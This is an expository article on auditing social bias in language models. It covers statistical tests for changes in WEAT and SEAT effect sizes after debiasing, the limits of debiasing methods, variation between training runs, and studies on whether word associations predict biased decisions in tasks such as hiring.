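"An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques for Pre-trained Language Models" reports that SEAT found no gender association in the original GPT-2, and treats this as a reason to question the test rather than as evidence that GPT-2 was unbiased. The paper also uses StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two collections of sentences that measure how often a model prefers a stereotype to its opposite. A model that chose at random would get a perfect score of 50%, so a method can appear to reduce bias by damaging the model.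 Sent-Debias, for example, lowered GPT-2's StereoSet score for gender from 62.7% to 56.1% but raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 30 to 65.

### Testing the change itself

Sent-Debias lowered BERT's effect on WEAT 8 from 0.78 to 0.41 and on WEAT 8b from 0.86 to 0.46. Only the WEAT 8b result kept its asterisk, even though it fell by slightly more, because it was still above the threshold of about 0.44.

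GPT-2's results for race show the same thing more strongly. Five of the seven lists were significant before CDA, but only the list for the angry black woman stereotype was significant afterward. It remained significant because its initial effect was the largest, even though that effect fell from 1.06 to 0.43, the second-largest drop of the seven.

Comparing "significant before" with "not significant after" repeats the error that Gelman warned about. What an auditor needs is a test of the difference, and because the same words appear in both measurements, it should be a paired test. None of the debiasing studies above reports one, but WEAT's formulas supply it. Let s₀(w) be a target word's score before debiasing and s₁(w) its score after, each averaged over the templates, and let σ₀ and σ₁ be the standard deviations over all target words. Each word's standardised change is

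$$c(w)=\frac{s_1(w)}{\sigma_1}-\frac{s_0(w)}{\sigma_0}$$

The mean of c(w) in X minus its mean in Y is exactly the change in d. The auditor reshuffles the words between X and Y, keeping each word's change attached to it, and counts how often the difference is at least as low as the real one. If debiasing affected both sets alike, the real split should not stand out. Under reshuffling, the standard deviation of the change in d is

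$$2\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{n}}$$

where n is the number of words per set and r is the correlation between the words' scores before and after. The more similar the two sets of scores, the smaller the change that the test can detect. Here are two invented lists with eight words per set and r = .8, which gives a standard deviation of 0.32:

| | d before | d after | p before | p after | p for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
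| List 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | .036 | .067 | .32 |
| List 2 | 1.60 | 0.90 | .0007 | .036 | .013 |

List 1 loses its significance without good evidence that anything changed. List 2 remains significant although its association clearly fell.

For BERT's drops of 0.37 and 0.40 to be significant at .05, the correlation r would have to be at least about .9. Meade and colleagues don't give scores for individual words, so readers can't calculate r from the paper. The drop on WEAT 8b in the 2020 study, from 0.636 to 0.540, would be significant only if r were above .99.

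A statistically significant fall in the effect size d can pass zero and reverse the association, as on WEAT 6b, so the auditor should report the final d with its sign alongside the test result.

### Word pairs and the limit of the debiasing theorem

Some associations may remain because the debiasing method didn't cover their words. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* proves what subtracting directions can achieve in static embeddings such as GloVe and word2vec. These models approximate a table of co-occurrence statistics, in which an unbiased word w has the same entry with both words of a pair, x and y.

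By the theorem, if one removes from w everything that lies along the differences x − y, the table rebuilt from the new vectors is unbiased for those pairs. The new vector is at right angles to every difference, so its dot product with x − y is zero. The model also has a second set of vectors for neighbouring words. If these are proportional to the word vectors, the corresponding product, which is the difference between the two table entries, is also zero.

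The theorem applies only if the model factorises its table without error, the vectors keep their original lengths, and debiasing removes all the differences, not just the few main directions. BERT doesn't factorise such a table and Sent-Debias removes only the main directions, so the theorem doesn't cover this case.

Even under ideal conditions, the guarantee covers only the chosen pairs. Suppose "he" minus "she" is (2, 0), "John" minus "Amy" is (1, 1), and the vector for "physics" is (0.6, 0.5). Its dot products with the two differences are 1.2 and 1.1. Removing the he-she direction changes "physics" to (0, 0.5) and the products to 0 and 0.5, so "physics" loses its link with the pronouns but keeps almost half of its link with the names.

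The paper suggests that this limit explains Gonen and Goldberg's (2019) well-known finding that words with the same gender stereotype still formed clusters after common debiasing methods. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but still lie near other stereotypically female occupations. Yarrabelly and colleagues got a similar result when they sorted 91 occupations into two clusters. The clusters matched the gender stereotypes 58.0% of the time in the original word2vec vectors and 58.3% after the best-known debiasing method. But the original vectors, trained on a small amount of text, had little clustering to remove. Even a random division would score about 54%, because the measure uses whichever labelling of the clusters fits better.

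### When the test uses the debiasing words

Meade and colleagues debiased for gender using word pairs such as "he" and "she" or "brother" and "sister". Their list contains 15 of the 16 gender words on WEAT 7 and 13 of the 16 on WEAT 8, but none of the first names on WEAT 6, 7b and 8b. A good result on WEAT 7 may therefore show only that the method worked on the words it was given.

George, Chew and Needell (2023) found a difference of this kind in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*. They trained GloVe ten times without debiasing and ten times with each of two debiasing methods. Counterfactual data substitution swaps gendered words in the training text. Their method, BIRM, corrects the co-occurrence counts before training. If text calls male engineers handsome three times as often as female ones, and two thirds of the engineers are men, BIRM reduces the count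 for "handsome" and "engineer" to 6/7 of its value, which is what it would be if half the engineers were women. BIRM identifies gender from pronouns and words such as "man" and "girl", not from names. The table gives the median effect size, with the lowest and highest of the ten runs in brackets.

| List | Original | BIRM | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT 6 (names) | 1.77 (1.73 to 1.79) | 1.71 (1.61 to 1.77) | 1.60 (1.44 to 1.65) |
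| WEAT 7 (group terms) | 0.90 (0.57 to 1.08) | 0.20 (−0.09 to 0.57) | −0.73 (−1.06 to −0.38) |
| WEAT 8 (group terms) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.12) | 0.24 (−0.40 to 0.90) | −0.62 (−1.11 to −0.10) |

In a typical run with either method, only WEAT 6 of the three tests shows a significant association in the expected direction. Since it was significant in all ten runs, chance is not a plausible explanation. But WEAT 6 also tests a different stereotype from the other two, so the names may not be the only reason for the result.

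George and colleagues then wrote lists without any explicitly gendered words. They used these to test, for example, whether stereotypically male adjectives such as "tough" were closer to mathematics and stereotypically female ones such as "sentimental" were closer to the arts. The median effect was 1.31 before debiasing, 1.14 after BIRM and 1.38 after substitution. On WEAT 7, substitution had appeared to remove and even reverse the association between gender and mathematics, but the indirect association was as strong as before. George and colleagues warn that using the same words for debiasing and testing makes it easy to overestimate how well a method works.

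Meade and colleagues' results give weaker support to this explanation. In BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, the two methods that subtract directions removed 6 of 10 detections on WEAT 7 and 8 but only 4 of 18 on the three lists with names. But the average effect size fell by almost the same amount, 0.35 on WEAT 7 and 8 and 0.32 on the lists with names. The lists with names mostly stayed significant because their effect sizes started higher, at an average of 0.98 compared with 0.75.

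Debiasing with words from a test list doesn't guarantee that the test will stop finding an association. In three cases where Meade and colleagues used a word list to debias for religion, the only remaining detection was on a test list that compares Christian and Muslim terms, even though nine of that list's 12 religious terms were among the debiasing words.

### Variation between training runs

A method that retrains the model can give a different result each time. In the original GloVe runs, the p-value on WEAT 7 ranged from .016 to .144, so the same training procedure produced a detection in some runs but not others. After BIRM, the effect on WEAT 8 ranged from −0.40 to 0.90. A researcher who trained the model only once could have gotten the highest value and reported a science stereotype that remained after debiasing (p = .041), or gotten the lowest and reported a reversal.

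Repeated runs can also show an improvement that p-values don't. On WEAT 6, nearly every p-value before and after debiasing was .000078, the lowest possible with eight names per set. But the effect was smaller in every one of the ten runs with substitution than in any of the ten original runs. If the method had made no difference, this would happen about once in 185,000 times.

Meade and colleagues trained their CDA and Dropout models with three seeds, but give the spread only for StereoSet. Their SEAT results therefore don't show how many of the 27 lost and 15 new detections would recur in another run.

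Even without retraining, one detection among six is weak evidence. SEAT's repeated sentences could raise the chance of at least one false detection in six independent tests from 26% to as high as 86%.

### Associations that appear only after debiasing

GPT-2 had no significant gender associations before debiasing and three after CDA. Taken literally, this would mean that training the model on equal numbers of male and female examples caused it to link men with mathematics and science.

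The results for Dropout point to a simpler explanation. They are almost identical to those for CDA, on the same three lists, although Dropout swaps no words. Both methods involve further training on Wikipedia, which probably changed the results. This training could have added a real association, or it could have changed the geometry of GPT-2's vectors so that the test picked up an association that was already there, as whitening did in Ono and colleagues' study.

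The positive controls can help decide between these explanations. If the original model fails on flowers and insects and the retrained one passes, the new gender detections are weak evidence of whether training made the model more biased. Another control is a model trained on the same Wikipedia text without swapped words or extra dropout.

Methods without retraining can also produce new detections. Liang and colleagues applied Sent-Debias to a version of BERT they had fine-tuned to judge whether a passage answers a question. On WEAT 8, the effect went from −0.09 to 0.72, well above the usual threshold if each sentence counts separately. Subtracting a direction changes the lengths of all the vectors and the angles between them, so it can alter associations unrelated to that direction.

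### How to find the cause of a remaining detection

An auditor can distinguish the main explanations by combining new words with repeated runs:

1. Before debiasing, divide the gender words into two halves at random. Use one half to debias the model and the other only for testing.
2. Write new versions of every list, with names and gender words that the debiasing didn't use.
3. Train several debiased models with different seeds, and equally many control models that receive the same extra training without the debiasing.
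4. In each run, calculate the change in d on the old lists, the new lists and the two positive controls.

| Explanation | New words on the remaining list | New gender words on the other lists | Other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method doesn't reach words of this kind | The association remains | No association | The same list remains |
| The other lists share words with the debiasing | The association remains | The associations return | The same list remains |
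| Chance | The association usually disappears | No association | A different list remains, or none |

If the associations return on the other lists, the remaining detection was not isolated. If only the names are still associated with a stereotype, the auditor can add some names to the debiasing words and test with others. If the effect also shrinks for the names used only in the test, this suggests that the method had missed the direction linking names to the stereotype. In any case, the original estimate for the remaining list is probably too high, because the auditor singled out that list for its significant result.

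The number of seeds matters most for short lists. The ten BIRM runs on WEAT 8 have a standard deviation of roughly 0.4, judging by their range. The average of three runs would have a standard error of about 0.24, as large as the median effect. The standard error falls to 0.13 with ten runs and to 0.07 with about 40.

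## Whether a detected association predicts biased behaviour

An association between female names and family words in a model's vectors leads to unequal treatment only when a system uses the vectors for a task, such as ranking job applicants, and the association changes the outcome. Researchers call tests like WEAT intrinsic measures and call comparisons of task outcomes extrinsic measures.

In the literature, "social bias" can mean an association in the representation, unequal treatment of the people a text is about, or sometimes worse service for the people who use the system. A detection on a word list is direct evidence only of such an association.

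### Changing the association and measuring the task

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested the link experimentally in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained word2vec and fastText, a related method that also builds vectors from parts of words, on English and Spanish text. They altered the associations by deleting up to 5% of the training text, removing stereotyped sentences to weaken an association and counter-stereotyped ones to strengthen it. They also used Attract-Repel, an algorithm that moves the vectors of chosen word pairs closer together or further apart after training.

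After each change, they reran WEAT, trained a task system on the altered vectors, and compared its precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds) between groups. For English, they used WEAT 6, 7 and 8, replacing the names in WEAT 6 with general gender words. They wrote new lists for Spanish because literal translations had kept names like "Amy" and made nearly all the science and arts nouns grammatically feminine.

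| Task | Groups compared | Correlation between WEAT and the task gap |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference (deciding whom a pronoun refers to) | Sentences that fit or contradict occupational stereotypes | Moderate and positive with word2vec, none with fastText |
| English hate speech detection | Abuse aimed at men or women | None overall. For recall, positive with Attract-Repel and negative with deleted sentences |
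| Spanish hate speech detection | Abuse aimed at women or others | Never positive. Negative for precision with fastText |
| Spanish hate speech detection | Abuse aimed at migrants or others | Positive only for recall with fastText and deleted sentences |

"Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias" found no relationship between WEAT scores and biased behaviour that held across tasks, languages and embeddings, and it advises against using WEAT to measure progress in debiasing. The one clear exception was in coreference, as one would expect, because the test sentences involve occupations, which are close to the career words of WEAT 6. Hate speech detection is much less related to gender associations such as whether "algebra" is closer to "he" than to "she".

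Two features of the design may have weakened the correlation. The words used to alter the embeddings came from the WEAT lists, expanded with their nearest neighbours to between 200 and 400 words. WEAT scores could therefore have changed more than the rest of the embedding, although a check showed that the clusters of words changed too. The task systems also learned from labelled data, which can add or cancel a bias. Before any alteration, the English hate speech detector with fastText was 10 points more precise for abuse aimed at men than at women, but with word2vec it was 4 points less precise.

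### People in the text and people who use the system

In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) object that the coreference test doesn't measure fairness to users. The test compares sentences about women with sentences about men, whereas they assess fairness by comparing how well a system works for female and male writers or readers.

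They illustrate the difference with an invented population from the north, east, west and south. People express sentiment in single words, and each group uses the name of one other group as a negative word. Southerners, for example, use "northern" that way. A classifier trained on this language learns that "northern" is negative, which is an association bias against northerners. Removing the association doesn't help northerners, who never use the word, but the classifier can no longer interpret a quarter of what southerners write. If it guesses among positive, negative and neutral for those words, its accuracy for southerners falls from 100% to 83%. (If it fell back on the most common label it would still be right, since half of all the words are negative, so the harm depends on how the classifier handles uninformative words.)

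Debiasing the words for a group helps its members only if they use those words more often than other people do, or use them differently. Cabello and colleagues cite several cases where other people use the words more often, such as Democrats on Twitter mentioning the Republican Party more than Republicans do.

They also compared 13 language models, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They measured the association of "he" and "she" with 60 occupations in three ways, two of them variants of WEAT. They measured fairness by checking whether each model's predictions for a missing word in a sentence matched men's answers better than women's. The two WEAT variants used the same words but took the vectors from different places, and gave different results on significance for 7 of the 13 models.

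Cabello and colleagues conclude that association and fairness are uncorrelated, but they report only the sign of each correlation. The scores they publish give these values:

| WEAT variant | Gap in the model's first guess | Gap in the rank of the right word |
|---|---|---|
| Word on its own, early layers averaged | .19 | .61 |
| Word within a template sentence | −.05 | −.15 |

A positive number means that models with a stronger male association also served men better. The correlation of .61 has a p-value of about .03, or .16 after a Bonferroni correction for the six pairs of measures in the study. This is weak evidence of a link. But with only 13 models, a correlation has to reach about .55 to be significant, so the sample can't rule out a link. The first-guess gaps were also small, at most 1.6 percentage points, which left little for the association to predict.

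To see what a correlation r is worth to an auditor, suppose that both scores follow a joint normal distribution. The probability that a model with an above-average association also has an above-average task gap is then

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

This gives 50% for r = 0, 56% for r = .19 and 71% for r = .61.

### Why the correlation is high in image retrieval

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, found a much stronger relationship, with an average rank correlation of .83 over 114 analyses. They studied two versions of CLIP and one of BLIP-2, models that represent pictures and text in one shared space. A typical analysis went as follows:

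1. Take 1,000 face images of one group, such as Black women, made by blending photographs.
2. For each image, subtract its mean cosine with 25 very negative words from its mean cosine with 25 very positive ones, and divide by the standard deviation of all 50 cosines. Each word stands in a sentence such as "This is the word happy."
3. Let the model retrieve the 500 sentences that best match the image, out of about 20,000, and average the pleasantness ratings that people gave to the words in them.
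4. Correlate the two scores across the 1,000 images.

Steps 2 and 3 are nearly the same measurement. Both depend on how close the image lies to positive and negative sentences in the same space, and the 50 words of the association test come from the lexicon that the model then searches. Ghate and colleagues argue that the correlation between the two scores isn't trivial, because it varied between groups and was as low as .51 for Asian men in one BLIP-2 analysis. But their baselines suggest that most of the correlation comes from the shared space. Pictures of animals, objects and scenes gave an average correlation of .86, about the same as faces.

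The correlation also concerns differences between images within a group. Among pictures of Black women, those that lie closer to negative words tend to retrieve more of these words. This doesn't show that a group's average association predicts how the model treats that group compared with others.

| | *Intrinsic Bias Metrics* | Ghate and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Altered versions of an embedding | Single images or texts in one model |
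| Additional training for the task | Yes | No |
| Content of test and task | Related at best | Nearly identical |
| Outcome | Gap in errors between groups | Pleasantness or group of the retrieved items |

An association test should therefore predict behaviour best when a system uses the tested vectors directly, as search and ranking systems do. Each further step of training can remove the association or introduce another bias.

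In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP models and compared the effects with the models' accuracy on 35 image tasks. More accurate models tended to have stronger associations on the positive controls (r = .56 for flowers and insects, .78 for instruments and weapons). This supports using those lists to check whether a model's vectors are good enough to test, but accuracy on image tasks doesn't measure unequal treatment.

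### A recruitment study with both kinds of test

Kitahara and Yamaguchi combined behavioural tests with WEAT in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, published in September 2026. They asked six open-weight chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to act as recruiters and rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. The candidate's profile gave a gender but no qualifications. Half of the 40 job postings used "agentic" words such as "competitive" and "decisive" and half used "communal" words such as "collaborative" and "supportive".

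| Candidate | Agentic posting | Communal posting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 6.72 | 7.53 | 0.82 |
| Man | 6.85 | 7.11 | 0.26 |

The difference was significant for women and not for men. Going by the reported p-values, the two differences are about two standard errors apart, so the evidence that the models treat women and men differently is weaker than the p-value for women alone (.00007 after correction) suggests. Most of the gender gap is in the communal postings, where women scored 0.42 above men, compared with 0.13 below them on agentic postings. When the models played a job seeker instead, female personas rated the two kinds of posting almost equally, at 8.35 and 8.47.

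For the association test, Kitahara and Yamaguchi used the postings as targets and eight male and eight female words from the 2017 study as attributes. Agentic postings were closer to the male words in both embedding models tested, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45. The ratings came from separate chat models, so Kitahara and Yamaguchi call the result indirect evidence that doesn't explain the behaviour or establish a cause.

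The same study gives another reason for caution, because the strength of the association didn't indicate which part of the posting affected the ratings. Job titles alone had effect sizes of 1.42 and 1.45, at least as large as the full descriptions' 1.01 and 1.45. But when the chat models were given only the titles, the gender effect wasn't significant, whereas the descriptions alone produced a difference of 0.69 for women.

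They ran no association test for race, but such a test could have badly mispredicted the behavioural results. Postings that stressed "cultural fit" lowered the average score of Black candidates from 8.45 to 6.25 and that of White candidates from 7.16 to 6.16. White candidates had the lowest average score under both kinds of posting. An auditor who found African American names closer to unpleasant words would have expected Black candidates to score lower than White candidates.

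### Association tests through prompts

Companies often don't release the vectors of their chat models, so researchers now test for associations by asking the models questions. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) sorts these tests into word association, text generation and decision-making tasks.

The best-known version comes from Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*. The prompt gives the model two group words, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and a shuffled list of attribute words, and asks it to write one of the two names after each word. Let N(g, A) be the number of words from attribute set A that the model assigns to group word g. With group words g and h and attribute sets A and B, the score is

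$$\text{bias}=\frac{N(g,A)}{N(g,A)+N(g,B)}+\frac{N(h,B)}{N(h,A)+N(h,B)}-1$$

The score is 1 if the model follows the stereotype for every word, 0 if the assignments are balanced and −1 if it reverses the stereotype throughout. In one example, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "boy", five of them sciences, and seven to "girl", five of them humanities, which gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = .43.

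The study tested 21 stereotypes on eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, with 33,600 prompts in total. Those models are now several generations old. GPT-4 had already passed the usual bias tests. On one benchmark of questions that don't give enough information to answer, it correctly declined to guess 98% of the time. In the word task, however, the models showed a stereotyped association that averaged about 0.4 standard deviations above zero, based on the reported t-statistic.

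The results varied by stereotype and by the words used for each group. Race gave the largest scores and religion the smallest, and for sexual orientation the models leaned in favour of gay people. The models linked the words "black" and "dark" strongly with negative words, African and Arab names less strongly, and Asian and Hispanic names not at all. "Black" and "white" also have meanings unrelated to people, which could have raised the score. Naming a group outright can also distort a test. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (2024) conjectures that some odd results for race arise because templates spell out labels that ordinary text often leaves unsaid.

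Instructions can also change a chat model's associations, so no single association score holds for every prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, measured how the pleasantness of the word "person" inside four chat models varied with the social groups named before it. Asking the models to review their understanding for stereotypes reduced this variation by 73% to 88%, depending on the model, but strengthened the association for some categories.

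### From prompted associations to decisions

Bai and colleagues also wrote a decision task for each stereotype. For example, the model invents short profiles of Julia and Ben, then decides who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. The models' decisions disadvantaged the stereotyped group more often than chance, though the effect was weaker than in the word task. Over all eight models, the 21 stereotypes divide as follows:

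| | Biased decisions | No significant bias in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Association in the word task | 17 | 2 (Buddhism, body weight) |
| No association in the word task | 2 (Asian names, Hispanic names) | 0 |

In the second row, the models showed no negative association with Asian and Hispanic names, yet they steered candidates with those names towards lower-status jobs. So when a test finds an association in only one word list, the lack of a detection in the others doesn't rule out biased decisions. The table can't show whether associations predict decisions in general, because almost every stereotype falls in the same cell.

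To test that, they had GPT-4 do both tasks in one prompt. A one-unit rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by 2.68, which would raise a probability of 50% to 73%. Scores from a separate embedding model predicted the decisions less well. But GPT-4's word assignments were already in its context when it made the decision, so part of the relationship may come from consistency within one answer. Running the tasks in separate conversations and comparing averages over many names would remove this problem.

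GPT-4's answers were less biased when it judged one person at a time instead of choosing between two. It agreed that female students should study science 91% of the time and the humanities 100% of the time. Bai and colleagues treat their association score as a first indicator of where to look for bias, and note that studies of people also disagree about how well implicit associations predict behaviour.

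### Standards from the social sciences

*Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* (Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan, 2025) argues that the field lacks criteria for choosing a bias test, a way to reconcile conflicting tests, and a theory of when a result will carry over to real use. Its framework, EcoLevels, classifies tests by level of abstraction and by ecological validity, meaning how closely they resemble real use. WEAT bears little resemblance to real use, so a conflict between WEAT and a hiring test needn't mean that either is wrong.

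Morehouse and colleagues draw lessons from social science, including understanding the construct one intends to measure, using conflicting results to refine a theory, and designing "no-lose" experiments. When only one word list shows an association, that means choosing a follow-up that will be informative whatever the result.

Behavioural tests can disagree with each other, however. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared a new score based on a model's internal representations with several behavioural measures. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score's rank correlation was 1.00 with a measure of group fairness and −0.94 with a measure of equal opportunity. If both figures cover the same cases, the two behavioural measures rank them in almost opposite orders, so no association score could have agreed with both. The published correlations are all values that a ranking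 of six items can produce, so they may be based on only six items, which would make them unstable. An auditor should therefore choose the behavioural measure before seeing its results.

### Matching the behavioural test to the list

A useful follow-up has the same groups and the same kind of attribute as the list with the detection, in a task that the system will really perform. Here are possible tests for the standard social lists:

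| List with the detection | Matched test | Result that the association predicts |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT 3, 4 or 5 | Rate or rank identical applications with European American and African American names | European American names do better |
| WEAT 6 | Assign a man and a woman to a management task and a family task | The man gets the management task more often |
| WEAT 7 | Recommend a mathematics or an arts course to otherwise identical students | More men get mathematics |
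| WEAT 8 | Recommend a science or an arts course to otherwise identical students | More men get science |
| WEAT 9 | Estimate how long a person with low mood or a physical illness will need support | Shorter estimates for low mood |
| WEAT 10 | Rate identical applications with names typical of younger and older people | Younger names do better |

The test for WEAT 9 refers to low mood because most words on the list describe it. A difference in the estimates might also be medically correct, so the auditor would need to compare them with real recovery times.

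Any change to the input can alter a model's answer, so the test needs controls. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) used good ones in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*. They put names from four groups (Black and White women and men) on otherwise identical résumés and had four embedding models rank them against job postings. Changing the name to one from another group pushed a résumé out of the top five almost half the time. As controls, they replaced names with others of similar frequency from the same group, swapped ten characters to imitate typing errors, or removed line breaks. Some of these changes had comparable effects. Frequent ranking changes are therefore poor evidence of discrimination unless they consistently favour one group.

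The direction of the bias also differed between models. With one embedding model, White women were the most frequent group among the top tenth of résumés for 48% of postings, and Black men for 4%. With another, White men were the most frequent group for 73% of postings, and White women for 5%. Seshadri and colleagues used these models to rank résumés directly, so the auditor can run the word list and the matched test on the same vectors. This makes the comparison more direct than in the recruitment study.

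The behavioural test also needs enough data to make a null result meaningful. Suppose a rating gap of 0.3 points would matter, and the difference between two versions of an application has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A one-sided test at .05 then needs about 155 pairs for a power of .8. If the average gap in those pairs is zero, true gaps above about 0.2 points fit the data poorly. Each pair should have its own two names, because using the same two names in all 155 pairs would repeat the error of counting SEAT sentences as separate names.

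If names from outside the list produce a gap in the predicted direction, and that gap is larger than the ones produced by swapping names within the same group, this would confirm that the detected association matters for this task. A gap near zero in a test of this size would weaken the case that the association predicts behaviour, even if the association in the vectors is real. A clear gap in the opposite direction would mean that the system is biased, but against a different group from the one the association predicted.

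To find out whether the bias is limited to the association that was detected, the auditor has to run the matched tests for the other lists too. If only WEAT 8 gave a significant result but the model steers women away from mathematics as much as from science, either WEAT 7 failed to detect an association that affects behaviour or the behaviour has another source. With access to the model's weights, the auditor can also weaken the science association and check whether the gap in course recommendations shrinks more than it does after an equally large change in an unrelated direction.
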